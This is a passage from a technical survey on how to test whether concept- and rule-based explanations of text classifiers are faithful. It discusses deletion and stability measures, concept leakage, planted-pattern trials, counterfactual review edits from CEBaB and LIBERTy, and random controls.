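| LENp | 0.049 | 0 |
| LIME, input divided into ranges | 0.441 | 1.403 |
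| LIME, input unchanged | 0.392 | 1.398 |

LENp's area is about a tenth of the original method's, although for single texts the two differ only in that LENp checks whether each condition raises the predicted probability. The deletion measure tests for much the same property, because its score improves if the probability falls when a feature changes. Most of the improvement was therefore close to guaranteed. LENp still helps readers by leaving out conditions in the original explanations that worked against the output. But the result is weak evidence that LENp describes the random forest eight times as well as LIME. The score also depends on a ranking of the conditions, which a printed rule doesn't show.

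Deleting words one at a time can miss important features when a text is redundant. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", deleting any one of the three adjectives hardly changes the model's output. Comprehensiveness reduces this problem because it also deletes several words at once.

The shortened texts may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so its output for them may be meaningless. Kumar and Ahuja argue that concepts have the same problem, and that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly. For example, if a researcher sets "food good" to zero for a restaurant review, the food is neither good nor bad nor unknown, which is true of no real review. A rule that requires "food not bad" would still hold, and the researcher might conclude that the food didn't matter. To find out whether it did, the researcher has to change "food good"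 to "food bad".

### Stability under small changes

People would find it hard to trust an explanation that changes completely when the input barely changes. Maximum sensitivity measures this as

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|,$$

where $\Phi(f,x)$ is the explanation for input $x$ and $r$ is the largest change allowed. Jain and colleagues tried ten random changes for each of 100 inputs and changed no feature by more than 0.02. LENp scored exactly zero.

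They had expected this, because a Logic Explained Network trains once on all the data, while LIME fits new weights around every input. The rule's conditions also depend only on whether a feature is above 0.5, so a change of 0.02 can reverse a condition only if the feature was already between 0.48 and 0.52. A decision tree scores zero for the same reason, as long as no change crosses one of its thresholds. A program that prints "food good, therefore positive" for every text, including complaints about the food, also scores zero.

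Researchers therefore learn little about a rule model from a zero. They would learn more by rephrasing reviews without changing their meaning and counting how often the selector picks a different rule. They would also need to change the meaning and check that the explanation changes too, because otherwise a selector that always picks the same rule would get the best score.

### Changing a concept's value

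Concept-based models allow a more direct test. A researcher can overwrite the encoder's decision, for example by changing "service good" from false to true, and see whether the output changes.

De Santis and colleagues did this by replacing predicted concepts with the correct labels. They gradually increased the probability of replacement from 0 to 1, plotted the gain in accuracy, and calculated the area under the curve, which is roughly the average gain in percentage points. These are the results for models trained with human concept labels.

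| Model | Restaurant reviews | Italian social media comments | Drug reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model that uses only concept scores | 0.51 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 1.29 | 4.55 | 2.21 |
| Concept Embedding Model | 1.86 | 10.11 | 2.47 |
| LICEM | 2.88 | 5.42 | 3.14 |

The Concept Embedding Model predicts the class from the concepts' embeddings in a way that people can't read, yet it gained most on the Italian comments. The linear model gained least everywhere, although its output depends only on the concept scores. A low gain therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its concepts. The linear model may have learned poor weights, since it classified only 71.4 per cent of the restaurant reviews correctly, against 89.9 per cent for LICEM. De Santis and colleagues also made such replacements with a probability of 0.5 while training the other three models, which may have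 increased those models' gains.

The gain also depends on the source of the concepts. When a language model supplied them directly, the linear model's gain on restaurant reviews rose to 2.88, close to LICEM's 3.03. The number of mistakes available to correct also affects the gain, so a model with a perfect encoder would gain nothing, however closely it followed its concepts.

The causal concept effect avoids this last problem because it doesn't involve accuracy. For a concept $j$ that is either present or absent, it is the average difference between the outputs with the concept switched on and off:

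$$\mathrm{CaCE}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x_n;\,c_j=1)-f(x_n;\,c_j=0)\bigr].$$

On the restaurant reviews, De Santis and colleagues found the largest effects for food and service. LICEM's effects were on average at least as large as those of the Concept Embedding Model, and larger than those of the Deep Concept Reasoner and the linear model. They infer that LICEM relies on the concept scores more than on other information in the embeddings.

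The earlier version of the paper, *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024), suggested that small effects in models with a plain concept layer might be a sign of leakage. The 2025 version instead attributes the linear model's small effects to underfitting, meaning the model hasn't learned the task well. Both are possible, and the measure can't distinguish them. A larger effect isn't always better, either. A model whose output depended as strongly on noise as on food would score well on responsiveness but would conflict with the average effects that Abraham and colleagues measured in CEBaB.

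A concept can have strong effects on individual texts but a small average effect. If it raises the output for half of the texts and lowers it equally for the other half, its average effect is zero. Rare concepts also appear unimportant when results are averaged over all texts. If 5 per cent of reviews praise the quiet, and removing this concept changes the class of 80 per cent of them, the class changes for only 4 per cent of all reviews. Le Bail and colleagues therefore report figures both for all texts and for those in which the concept is active. They also report the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which also captures changes too small to alter the class. If the probabilities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the class stays the same but the distance is 0.3.

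If a model has a rule selector, overwriting a concept doesn't change which rule it picks, because the text stays the same. Suppose the selector has picked rule 11 of the review rulebook, "food bad, ambience not bad and noise unknown, therefore positive". If a researcher changes the food from bad to good, the rule's conditions no longer hold, and the review is no longer classified as positive even though the food is better. If the researcher had edited the text instead, the selector might have switched to rule 9, and the output would have stayed positive. Overwriting a concept therefore tests only the last step, which follows the rule anyway, so testing the whole model requires edited reviews.

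### Leakage through concept scores

A model can respond to every change in its concepts and still misuse them through leakage. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) point out that leakage allows accurate classification even when the encoder does not detect the concepts faithfully.

In this invented example, 200 reviews all praise the food. Half are positive overall, and the other half are negative because of the service. "Food good" is true of all of them, so it contains no information about the label. But the encoder outputs 0.9 for the positive reviews and 0.6 for the negative ones, perhaps because it partly responds to the general tone. If the task predictor calculates $\sigma(20c-15)$ from the score $c$, it outputs about 0.95 for the positive reviews and 0.05 for the negative ones, so it classifies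 all 200 correctly. The encoder also counts as 100 per cent accurate, because every score is above the usual threshold of 0.5. An explanation would attribute each answer to the food, even though the food was equally good in all the reviews.

Rounding the scores at 0.5 removes this information. Every review then has the value 1, so any predictor has to give all of them the same answer, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. The fall from 100 to 50 per cent is an imperfect measure of leakage, because a score may also reflect how good the food was. If "wonderful" food gets 0.9 and "decent" food 0.6, the difference is part of what the concept means. A stricter test compares the food scores in pairs of reviews that differ only in the service. Any systematic difference between those scores is leakage.

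Rounding doesn't remove the information in the encoder's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 reviews don't mention the ambience, and half of them are positive. The encoder wrongly marks "ambience good" in 100 of the positive reviews and in none of the negative ones. It is right 90 per cent of the time, but each of its 100 mistakes reveals the label. A rule with the condition "ambience good" would be correct for all 100, none of which describes the ambience. In a model with a selector, rounding affects only the concepts, because the selector has its own access to the text.

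High concept accuracy does not show that an encoder recognises the concepts. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* includes a baseline that gives all texts of a class the same concept labels, with favourable concepts for positive texts and the opposite for negative ones. On the Italian comments, this baseline appeared to be more accurate than annotation by a language model. The language model was ahead only on the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. An encoder that recognised only the class could therefore have done quite well on concept accuracy.

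De Santis and colleagues use a measure that is even easier to satisfy. They compare the number of concepts that a model marks as present with the number that are present. If a review describes good food and good service, an encoder that marks good ambience and good noise instead would score perfectly, because both counts are two.

### Missing concepts

Leakage can raise accuracy most when the list of concepts omits something important. Bhan and colleagues therefore try to make the list complete. A small language model assigns topics to each text, a clustering program groups similar topics into candidate concepts, and the method adds the candidates to the classifier one at a time, starting with the most important.

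During training, a second connection runs directly from the text's representation to the output. This residual connection can supply whatever the concepts lack, so that the information doesn't have to pass through the concept scores. Its importance for a given text and class is

$$I_r=\frac{|r|}{|r|+\sum_j|a_j c_j|},$$

where $r$ is its contribution to the score of the class and $a_j c_j$ is the contribution of concept $j$. If the residual connection contributes 2 and three concepts contribute 3, 2 and 1, its importance is 2/8, or 25 per cent. Bhan and colleagues average this over texts and classes. They stop adding concepts when the moving average over four rounds no longer falls, choose the version in which the residual connection mattered least, and remove the connection.

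A low value may mean that the concepts now cover everything the classifier needs, or that their scores already contain the missing information through leakage, so the residual connection has nothing to add. Training penalises large weights in the residual connection, which could make leakage more likely.

Their results don't rule out leakage. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, BERT without concepts was 99.4 per cent accurate, and two versions of their model, with 10 and 16 concepts, reached 99.3 and 99.4 per cent. But the F1 scores for detecting the concepts were only 60.8 and 52.9 per cent. It is surprising that such unreliable concepts support almost perfect classification, unless their scores contain information about the class that isn't part of their meaning. The low F1 scores could also reflect errors in the concept labels, which come from a language model and not from people.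 Bhan and colleagues mainly report accuracy, concept detection, the number of concepts and their diversity, none of which tests for leakage directly. Comparing accuracy before and after rounding the concept scores would be a simple way to test for it.

### Reliability and validity

Because so many measures are available, researchers need a way to judge them. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) used two criteria from psychological testing, reliability (whether a measure gives similar results when repeated) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). They examined 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Half were single neurons, and half came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal representations into simpler parts.

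To test reliability, they calculated each measure twice and compared its results across ten batches of text. Four measures scored below the usual minimum of 0.9 on at least one of these tests. One of the four was a score from a language model that summarises a concept, then uses the summary to predict where the concept is active. This score changed when the measure was repeated, and it cost about a dollar per concept.

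To test the validity of the automatic measures, three people rated how readable the concepts were. The best automatic measure of readability on the input side was the average similarity in meaning between the words that activate a concept and the words around them that matter most. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the language model's score. But a concept that responds to "awful", "dull" and "tedious" would probably score well too, although it may represent nothing more specific than a bad review.

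Faithfulness has no human ratings to compare against, so Li and colleagues could only check whether the faithfulness measures agreed with each other. They tested six measures, which removed a concept or changed it slightly and recorded the effect on the output in different ways. Each measure was highly consistent across batches, at 0.93 or more, but the average correlation between measures was only about 0.5. It drops to 0.40 without two pairs of nearly identical measures, which differ only in whether they use the predicted or the correct word.

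Two scores meant to measure faithfulness, the effect of removing a concept on the model's error and the effect of a slight change on the predicted word, had a correlation of only 0.13. The first had a higher correlation, 0.27, with the similarity measure for readability, which has nothing to do with faithfulness. So when researchers report only one faithfulness score, another reasonable score might have ranked the same explanations quite differently.

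### Optimising the score directly

Researchers usually invent an explanation method and compare its faithfulness score with those of older methods. Zhou and Shah point out that a program could instead search for the explanation with the best score. Some measures don't require a search. Occlusion, for example, removes one word at a time and defines each word's importance as the change in the output. No other method can do better on the measure of whether removing the top word changes the class, because occlusion's top word is the one whose removal changes the output most.

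Comprehensiveness and sufficiency require a search because a 19-word sentence has about $1.2\times10^{17}$ possible word rankings. Zhou and Shah's program builds rankings one word at a time, starting with each word in first place. At each step, it keeps the 100 best partial rankings and extends each with every remaining word, until all the words are ranked. They tested it on short film reviews.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
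|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |

SHAP, like LIME, estimates how much each word contributes to the output. Direct search beat both on the measures it had optimised, as expected. Zhou and Shah report that its rankings also did well on average on other measures, and they found no strong evidence that the rankings exploited quirks of the model. They recommend direct search as a method in its own right.

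However, the score can then no longer serve as independent evidence. Zhou and Shah also argue the reverse, that for any explanation method, someone can define a measure on which it comes first, such as closeness to that method's own output. They conclude that researchers should test whether explanations are useful for a practical task. Similarly, if researchers choose a rulebook from many candidates because it agrees best with the model, they need new texts and preferably a different measure to evaluate it.

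### A measure that needs no reference explanation

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to deletion measures because methods such as LIME also work by changing inputs, so the measure and the method share assumptions. They want a measure that takes account of the particular case and model, and that doesn't depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. Their proposed measure, AXE, resembles a simulatability test with a simple program in place of a person.

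For each case, AXE takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the original case from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of cases for which the prediction is correct.

In their illustration, a model's output depends only on whether the first of two features is above zero. For a case where both features equal 2, neighbours with a similar first feature all have the same output, so an explanation naming that feature scores about 1. Neighbours with a similar second feature have mixed outputs, so an explanation naming that feature scores about 0.5. A measure based on small changes to the input gives both explanations zero, because a small change doesn't take a feature from 2 to below zero.

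Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE on models built to mislead explanation methods. The models based decisions about credit and crime only on a protected characteristic, such as gender or race, but behaved differently on artificial inputs so that LIME or SHAP would attribute the decisions to a harmless feature. In all ten comparisons, AXE scored the correct explanation at 0.955 or higher and the false ones at 0.765 or lower. Two measures based on changing the inputs failed in three and seven of the ten comparisons, respectively.

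These experiments used tables of data and lists of important features. AXE could naturally be extended to a table of 12 restaurant concepts, but it would have two weaknesses there. It gives high scores to features that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. If a model's output depends only on the food, and 90 per cent of restaurants with good food also have good service and vice versa, an explanation that names the service could score close to 0.9. AXE also doesn't measure the direction of a feature's influence, so "food bad, therefore negative" and "food bad, therefore positive" would get the same score.

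### The choice of surrogate

Explanations that list concepts and their importance don't produce an output by themselves. To compare them with a model, researchers need a surrogate, a procedure that turns the explanation into an output. Kumar and Ahuja show that the result of the comparison can depend more on the surrogate than on the explanation.

The SURF paper used an image classifier whose last step is perfectly explained by the weights of its final layer. It then replaced the importance values in this explanation with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should give a worse score each time. The table compares two existing surrogates with SURF, which is a weighted sum. The percentages give the share of images for which the surrogate chose the same class as the model.

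| Explanation | Trained network | Reconstruction plus the original final layer | SURF | SURF: error in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importance | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importance and concepts | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The trained network did far better with random concepts than with the perfect explanation. It has about a million adjustable weights, so its result depends heavily on what it learns. The second surrogate's result didn't change when the importance values were random, because it never uses them. SURF's result did change, but only in the last column, which is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. SURF still chose the same class as the model almost every time, so measuring only agreement on the class would not have revealed the problem.

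SURF has an advantage in this test because its formula has the same form as the layer it explains, so it must give the perfect explanation a perfect score. It also works only for the final layer. But Kumar and Ahuja's main requirement, that a surrogate should be simple enough to represent what a person could do with the explanation, applies to rules too.

By this standard, the selector is an unsuitable surrogate for a rulebook, because readers have only the rules. For the review rulebook, a simple replacement would call a review positive if rule 9, 10 or 11 is true, and negative otherwise. Researchers could then measure how often this procedure agrees with the full model.

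## Trials on tasks where the answer is known

Researchers often test a method first on a task with known rules and, if it finds them, trust the rules it learns from real data. Debot and colleagues, for example, report exact results for digits before turning to restaurant reviews.

The strategy assumes that the real task meets the conditions that let the method succeed on the artificial one. A rule learner can find the correct rules only if the available concepts determine the label, the encoder detects them reliably and the rulebook has room for every rule. Researchers can design a digit task to meet these conditions, but they have much less control over whether a task based on restaurant reviews meets them.

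### Recovering known rules

Barbiero and colleagues tested the Deep Concept Reasoner on three tasks with known rules. In the simplest, XOR, each input consists of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The two concepts are whether each number is above 0.5, and the label is 1 if exactly one concept is true. The model produced all four correct rules, with error rates between 0 and 0.02 per cent. In the Trigonometry task, the concepts are whether each of three hidden numbers is positive. The two printed rules give the label 1 if all three are positive and 0 if none is, and both have an error rate of zero.

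Barbiero and colleagues' error rates measure how often a rule with rounded values gives a different label from the model's own unrounded rule. A low rate means that rounding changes little, but the rules may still be wrong. Checking whether they are correct requires comparing them with the true rules by eye.

For Trigonometry, this comparison is less favourable than it looks. The true label is 1 if the sum of the first two hidden numbers is positive. The third number is therefore irrelevant, but it appears even in the rules that Barbiero and colleagues list as the ground truth. In half of all cases the first two numbers have opposite signs, and the label then depends on which is further from zero. The concepts don't contain this information, so no fixed set of rules over them could be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Barbiero and colleagues print four mistakes from this task and attribute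 them to wrongly predicted concepts, but in all four the predicted signs of the first two numbers differ, so mistakes like these would occur even with perfect concepts.

Digit addition is a much better test. The model sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum, without labels for the single digits. It sorts each image into one of ten unnamed categories, which serve as the concepts. Its accuracy was 97.4 per cent, compared with 97.2 to 98.0 per cent for four systems that had the rules of addition from the start. All but one of its rules were correct. Barbiero and colleagues had to match the unnamed categories to digits by hand. That is harmless here because the same matching has to make a hundred rules correct. With reviews, someone deciding whether an unnamed category means "slow service" or "unfriendly staff" could much more easily choose the name that makes a rule look sensible.

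Debot and colleagues tested the Memory Reasoner on digit addition with labelled concepts, and it found every correct rule for every sum in all three runs. In another task they coloured digits red or green at random and asked whether each digit was even or odd. The model again found all the correct rules, which depend on the digit and not the colour.

These results are good evidence that the training procedure can find exact rules, but the conditions and settings differed considerably from those used for the reviews.

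| | Digit addition | Coloured digits | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the concepts determine the label? | yes | yes | no |
| Concept accuracy | 99.74% | 99.82% | 92.70% |
| What the rule selector sees | predicted concepts | representation of the image | BERT's representation of the text |
| Maximum number of rules per class | 20 | 6 | 15 |
| Weight of accuracy in training | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

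The addition task had about one wrong concept in every 19 pairs of digits, while the reviews had almost one each, even though the concept accuracies look similar. The selector's input may matter even more. In the addition task it received only the predicted concepts, so it couldn't get the answer directly from the image. Debot and colleagues present this as an alternative design that works when the list of concepts is complete. They didn't use it for the reviews, so the success on addition is weak evidence about a selector that reads the whole text.

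The correct rules also suited the method. Training rewards rules that resemble the examples they apply to, and a correct rule for addition describes its examples completely, with one digit present in each image and all others absent. For coloured digits, the correct rule has to leave out colour, but the random colouring made this easy. Every digit appeared in both colours, so a condition on colour would have failed for about half of the examples. Separate rules for red and green digits would also have required ten rules per class, and the limit was six. If every 3 in the training data had been red, the same reward would have favoured adding "red" to the rule for 3. The aspects of a restaurant visit don't vary at random like these colours, so nothing similar keeps unnecessary conditions out of the rules learned from reviews.

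### Missing concepts and small rulebooks

When Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for 0 and 1 from the addition task, the Memory Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 97.25 to 94.65 per cent, but its rules became much worse. It still found all the correct rules for sums from 11 to 18, which never involve a 0 or a 1, but for the other 11 sums it learned rules such as "one digit is 3, therefore the sum is 4".

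The concepts alone do not account for all of this accuracy. If all digits are equally common, 64 per cent of pairs contain neither 0 nor 1, and the remaining concepts determine their sum. For the other 36 per cent, the best guess is right half the time. A classifier that uses only the concepts could therefore reach about 82 per cent, and the best one that Debot and colleagues tested, a decision tree, reached 77.63 per cent. The rest of the Memory Reasoner's accuracy came from its selector's access to the images.

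The rulebook also contains plainly false rules, such as "3 and 5, therefore the sum is 0", which the model learned only for answering "no".

Another experiment limited the rulebook to nine rules per sum, although a sum of 9 needs ten. The model then merged rules. In one merged rule for a sum of 3, the first digit may be 1 or 3 and the second may be 0 or 2. This rule covers 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, but also the wrong pairs 1 + 0 and 3 + 2, so the selector has to avoid it for those two.

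A sum of 3 has only four correct rules, so nine should have been enough. The small rulebook may not have been the only cause, because Debot and colleagues also changed the selector's input in this experiment from the predicted concepts to a representation of the images. A selector with more information can make a merged rule work, so training is less likely to split it. Testing each change separately would show which mattered.

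To repair the rulebook, they used a program to compare the learned rules with the true ones, added all but one of the missing rules, and continued training. In every run, the model corrected its remaining rules. For example, after they added "1 and 2, therefore 3", the merged rule became "3 and 0, therefore 3". This shows that people can improve a rulebook by adding good rules, but the program needed the true rules to identify the missing ones.

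For text, the list of concepts is almost always incomplete. The five-star review "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" contains nothing about the four aspects that the concepts cover. Missing concepts may reduce accuracy less in reviews than in the digit experiment, because the Memory Reasoner was 1.3 percentage points ahead of the best classifier that uses the concepts alone, compared with 17 points for digits. But missing concepts are much harder to notice in reviews. Anyone who can add knows that "3, therefore 4" lacks a condition, whereas "food not bad, therefore positive" sounds complete even if the rating depended on the price or the company.

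A more informative trial would use real reviews and replace only their labels. Researchers could choose a rule over the 12 concepts, relabel every review with it and train the model exactly as for the original ratings. This would keep the natural language, the encoder's mistakes and the selector's access to the text. Researchers could then hide one aspect and see how the rules change. If the method failed to recover a simple rule under these conditions, they would have little reason to trust its rules for the original ratings. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* already relabels the reviews with a voting rule, which could be a starting point.

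### Planting a pattern in real text

Researchers can also plant a single pattern in a real dataset and leave most of the data unchanged. They then know one thing the model relies on and can check whether an explanation reports it. Zhou and Shah used tests with known answers to check explanations they had optimised for a deletion score, and these explanations did about as well as those from established methods.

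In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a careful version of this test for methods that score how important each word is. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent with copies of existing texts that had invented words inserted at random positions. The invented words alone determined each copy's label. In the simplest pattern, one word indicated the label. In another, that word counted only if a second invented word was also present. In the third, two words always appeared together and their order determined the label.

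Before testing any explanation, Bastings and colleagues confirmed that the models used the pattern. The models were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on new texts that all contained it. Models of the same type trained on the original data scored 50 per cent on these texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked words that were planted. For a pattern of two words, they looked at the top two, so a method that always finds only one of the planted words scores 0.5. The table gives results for the longer film reviews. An LSTM is an older type of network than BERT and reads a text word by word.

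| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

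The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word's numerical representation. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by that representation, and integrated gradients averages the reaction over many steps between an empty text and the real one. For the LSTM, all four methods were perfect with one planted word, but none was reliable with two. The size of the gradient worked best for BERT but was one of the worst methods for two-word patterns in the LSTM. Success in a simple trial therefore didn't carry over to a slightly harder pattern in the same dataset, or to another type of model.

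This is a concern for rule learners because most interesting rules combine several conditions. A rule could in principle describe a planted pattern more completely than a list of important words. Two highlighted words don't show whether the model needs both, while the rule "if the first word and the second word appear, then positive" does. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that word scores show neither the model's logic nor how features interact.

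However, a planted word can appear in a rulebook only if there is a concept for it. Suppose researchers planted an invented word in positive restaurant reviews and then trained the Memory Reasoner. The selector could learn to pick a rule without conditions whenever the word appeared, and the rulebook would not show the pattern. To detect it, the researchers would have to add a thirteenth concept for the word or examine which texts lead the selector to pick each rule.

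### Do planted patterns resemble natural ones?

Bastings and colleagues modelled their patterns on real cases. Earlier studies had found that film review classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The meaning of such a rating also depends on several words in a particular order, since "3" alone doesn't indicate a bad film. To make the two-word patterns more realistic, Bastings and colleagues inserted one of the invented words into ordinary texts without changing the label, so the model couldn't treat every text with such a word as artificial.

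The invented words have no meaning of their own and the pattern is always right, whereas natural patterns are usually less reliable and overlap with the actual content. A reviewer who mentions a birthday may be in a good mood, may have ordered a better meal or may be more likely to praise the staff, so there is no clear point at which a link between birthdays and good ratings becomes spurious. A natural pattern can also involve dozens of related words, and a model may rely on it only when the rest of the text is ambiguous. The noise words that Jain and colleagues planted to test LENp were somewhat closer to natural patterns, because they affected only about a third of the training data.

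A planted pattern is an easy case. If a method can't find an invented word that determines the label every time, it is unlikely to find a weak natural pattern, so a failure is strong evidence against the method. A success shows only that the method can find patterns about as obvious as the planted one.

### Measuring the effect of a concept

CEBaB offers a partial reference for natural text. Researchers can run a classifier on both versions of an edited review, measure how its output changes and check whether an explanation predicts this change. For a review $x$ and its edited version $x'$, the effect and the average error of an explanation are

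$$\Delta(x,x')=f(x')-f(x),\qquad \text{error}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathrm{dist}\bigl(\Delta(x,x'),\,e(x,c')\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the list of class probabilities, $D$ is the set of pairs, and $e(x,c')$ is the change the explanation predicts if the edited concept takes the value $c'$.

Abraham and colleagues give "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" as an edited version of the lobster sentence. Suppose a classifier's probabilities for negative, neutral and positive are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the original and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the edited version. The effect of the bad food is then (0.6, −0.1, −0.5). If an explanation predicts (0.3, 0.1, −0.4), the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.37$. Abraham and colleagues also use two distances that separate direction from size. The cosine distance depends only on direction and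 is about 0.08 here, so the explanation predicts almost the right kind of change. The difference in length is 0.28, because the predicted change is too small.

The next table gives their results for BERT with five star ratings. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Euclidean distance | Direction only | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Similar review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
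| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

"Similar review", a simple baseline, finds another real review with the aspects the edited version should have and uses the classifier's output for that review. The S-Learner fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from the aspects. INLP removes a concept from the classifier's internal representation. TCAV measures how the output changes when the representation moves towards a concept, and ConceptSHAP divides the credit for an output among the concepts.

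The baseline was best at predicting the size of an effect and came close to the best method on direction. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than random predictions on direction. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the baseline and the S-Learner receive the direction of the aspect's change and predictions of the other aspects, while INLP, TCAV and ConceptSHAP don't. But it shows that a sophisticated explanation can be less informative than looking up a similar review.

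Abraham and colleagues also compared the effects on BERT with those on the crowdworkers' ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's rating by 1.90 stars and people's by 1.84. The same change in service raised them by 1.42 and 0.98 stars, so BERT appears to react to service about 45 per cent more strongly than people do, although some of the difference may come from averaging over different pairs. A faithful rulebook should reproduce the effects on BERT, including any exaggerated reaction to service. The effects on people can be used to check whether a rulebook is right about restaurants.

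The edits aren't perfect, because people often change more than one thing. One Shorebreak text was meant to make the ambience bad and the other to leave it out, but the change from "hated" to "loved" also reversed the overall verdict. The calculation attributes the whole four-star difference to the ambience. Such extreme cases are probably unusual. CEBaB contains 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal, and most of these pairs differ by at most one star.

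### Generating the edited texts

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human edits only approximate what the author would have written if the facts had been different. They also consider CEBaB's reviews too short and its four concepts too simple. Their three datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence prediction.

For each dataset, Toker and colleagues write down a causal model, which specifies how each concept depends on others and on random noise. A language model then turns the concepts into a text, using a template and a description of the author. To create the second version, they change one concept, recalculate all the concepts that depend on it and have the language model rewrite the text, with everything random held fixed. If a candidate's education changes, for example, the work experience may change too. The resulting effect therefore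 includes indirect consequences, which CEBaB's editors tried to exclude.

Toker and colleagues also add a measure called order-faithfulness, for explanations that rank concepts without estimating the size of their effects. Suppose better food raises the probability of "positive" by 0.5 and less noise raises it by 0.1. An explanation that gives them importance scores of 8 and 3 ranks them correctly, even though the scores aren't probabilities. Order-faithfulness is the share of such comparisons that an explanation gets right.

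Methods that look for similar texts again did best overall, but they left much room for improvement. This time they found similar texts by comparing the internal representations of a model trained on the same dataset. Some language models, such as GPT-4o, reacted very little to demographic concepts, possibly because their developers had trained them not to. An explanation that gave race a large role in such a model's decisions might therefore be wrong even if it sounded plausible.

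The drawback of this control is that a language model writes all the texts, which is why Toker and colleagues call their pairs "silver". A method might do well on the regular style of generated CVs and worse on real ones. But the datasets have an advantage for rule learning, because the causal model contains a formula for every concept, including the one that the classifier has to predict. Researchers could use these formulas to work out which rules are correct, apart from the noise, and then test whether a rule learner finds them in longer texts with more complicated concepts.

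### From effects to rules

Different rulebooks can give every concept the same average effect, so knowing the effects isn't enough to identify the rules. Suppose that half of all reviews praise the food and that, independently, half praise the service. One rulebook labels a review positive if it praises both, and another if it praises at least one. Praise for the food changes the label only when the service is also praised under the first rulebook, and only when it isn't under the second. Each condition holds for half of all reviews, so food has an average effect of 0.5 under both rulebooks, and the same is true of service. Yet the rulebooks give different labels to the half of reviews that praise only one of the two.

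Individual pairs can distinguish the two rulebooks. If the service is bad and an edit adds praise for the food, the label changes under the second rulebook but not under the first. CEBaB contains 9,768 pairs, and the 81 combinations of aspects allow 324 different changes to a single aspect, so each change has about 30 pairs on average. But the pairs are unevenly distributed, and only 468 change noise between unknown and good or bad, an average of fewer than nine for each possible change of this kind. Even a complete set of effects would not identify a single rulebook, because different rulebooks can give the same answer for every combination.

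But researchers can use effects to show that a rulebook is wrong. They can apply the rules to the aspects of both reviews in a pair, without the selector, and compare the predicted change with the change in the model's output. If a review counts as positive whenever rule 9, 10 or 11 of the printed review rulebook is true, changing the food from bad to good never turns a negative review into a positive one. In CEBaB's two-class version, the same change raises the share of positive labels by 77 percentage points on average. The model classifies most reviews correctly, so its output must depend on the food in a way that these rules don't show.

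## Comparison with random and rival rule sets

A score for learned rules, such as plausibility, accuracy or agreement, means little until researchers have applied the same procedure to something that can't be meaningful, such as random rules. Even a rulebook that does much better than random rules may have rivals that predict the labels equally well for different reasons.

### Five controls

In a control, researchers break one of the links that could give the rules their meaning, then repeat the whole procedure and calculate the same score.

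| Control | What researchers change | What a good score on the control would show |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | They distribute the labels among the texts at random before any training. | The score doesn't depend on whether the rules fit the class. |
| Untrained encoder | They give the network that reads the text random weights. | The score comes from the words themselves or the model's design, not from what the encoder learned. |
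| Random concepts | They keep the trained network but replace each concept with a random mixture of its internal values. | Information about the label gets through whatever the concepts mean. |
| Random rules of equal length | They draw the conditions at random, with as many per rule as in the learned rulebook. | Rules of this length do well whatever they contain. |
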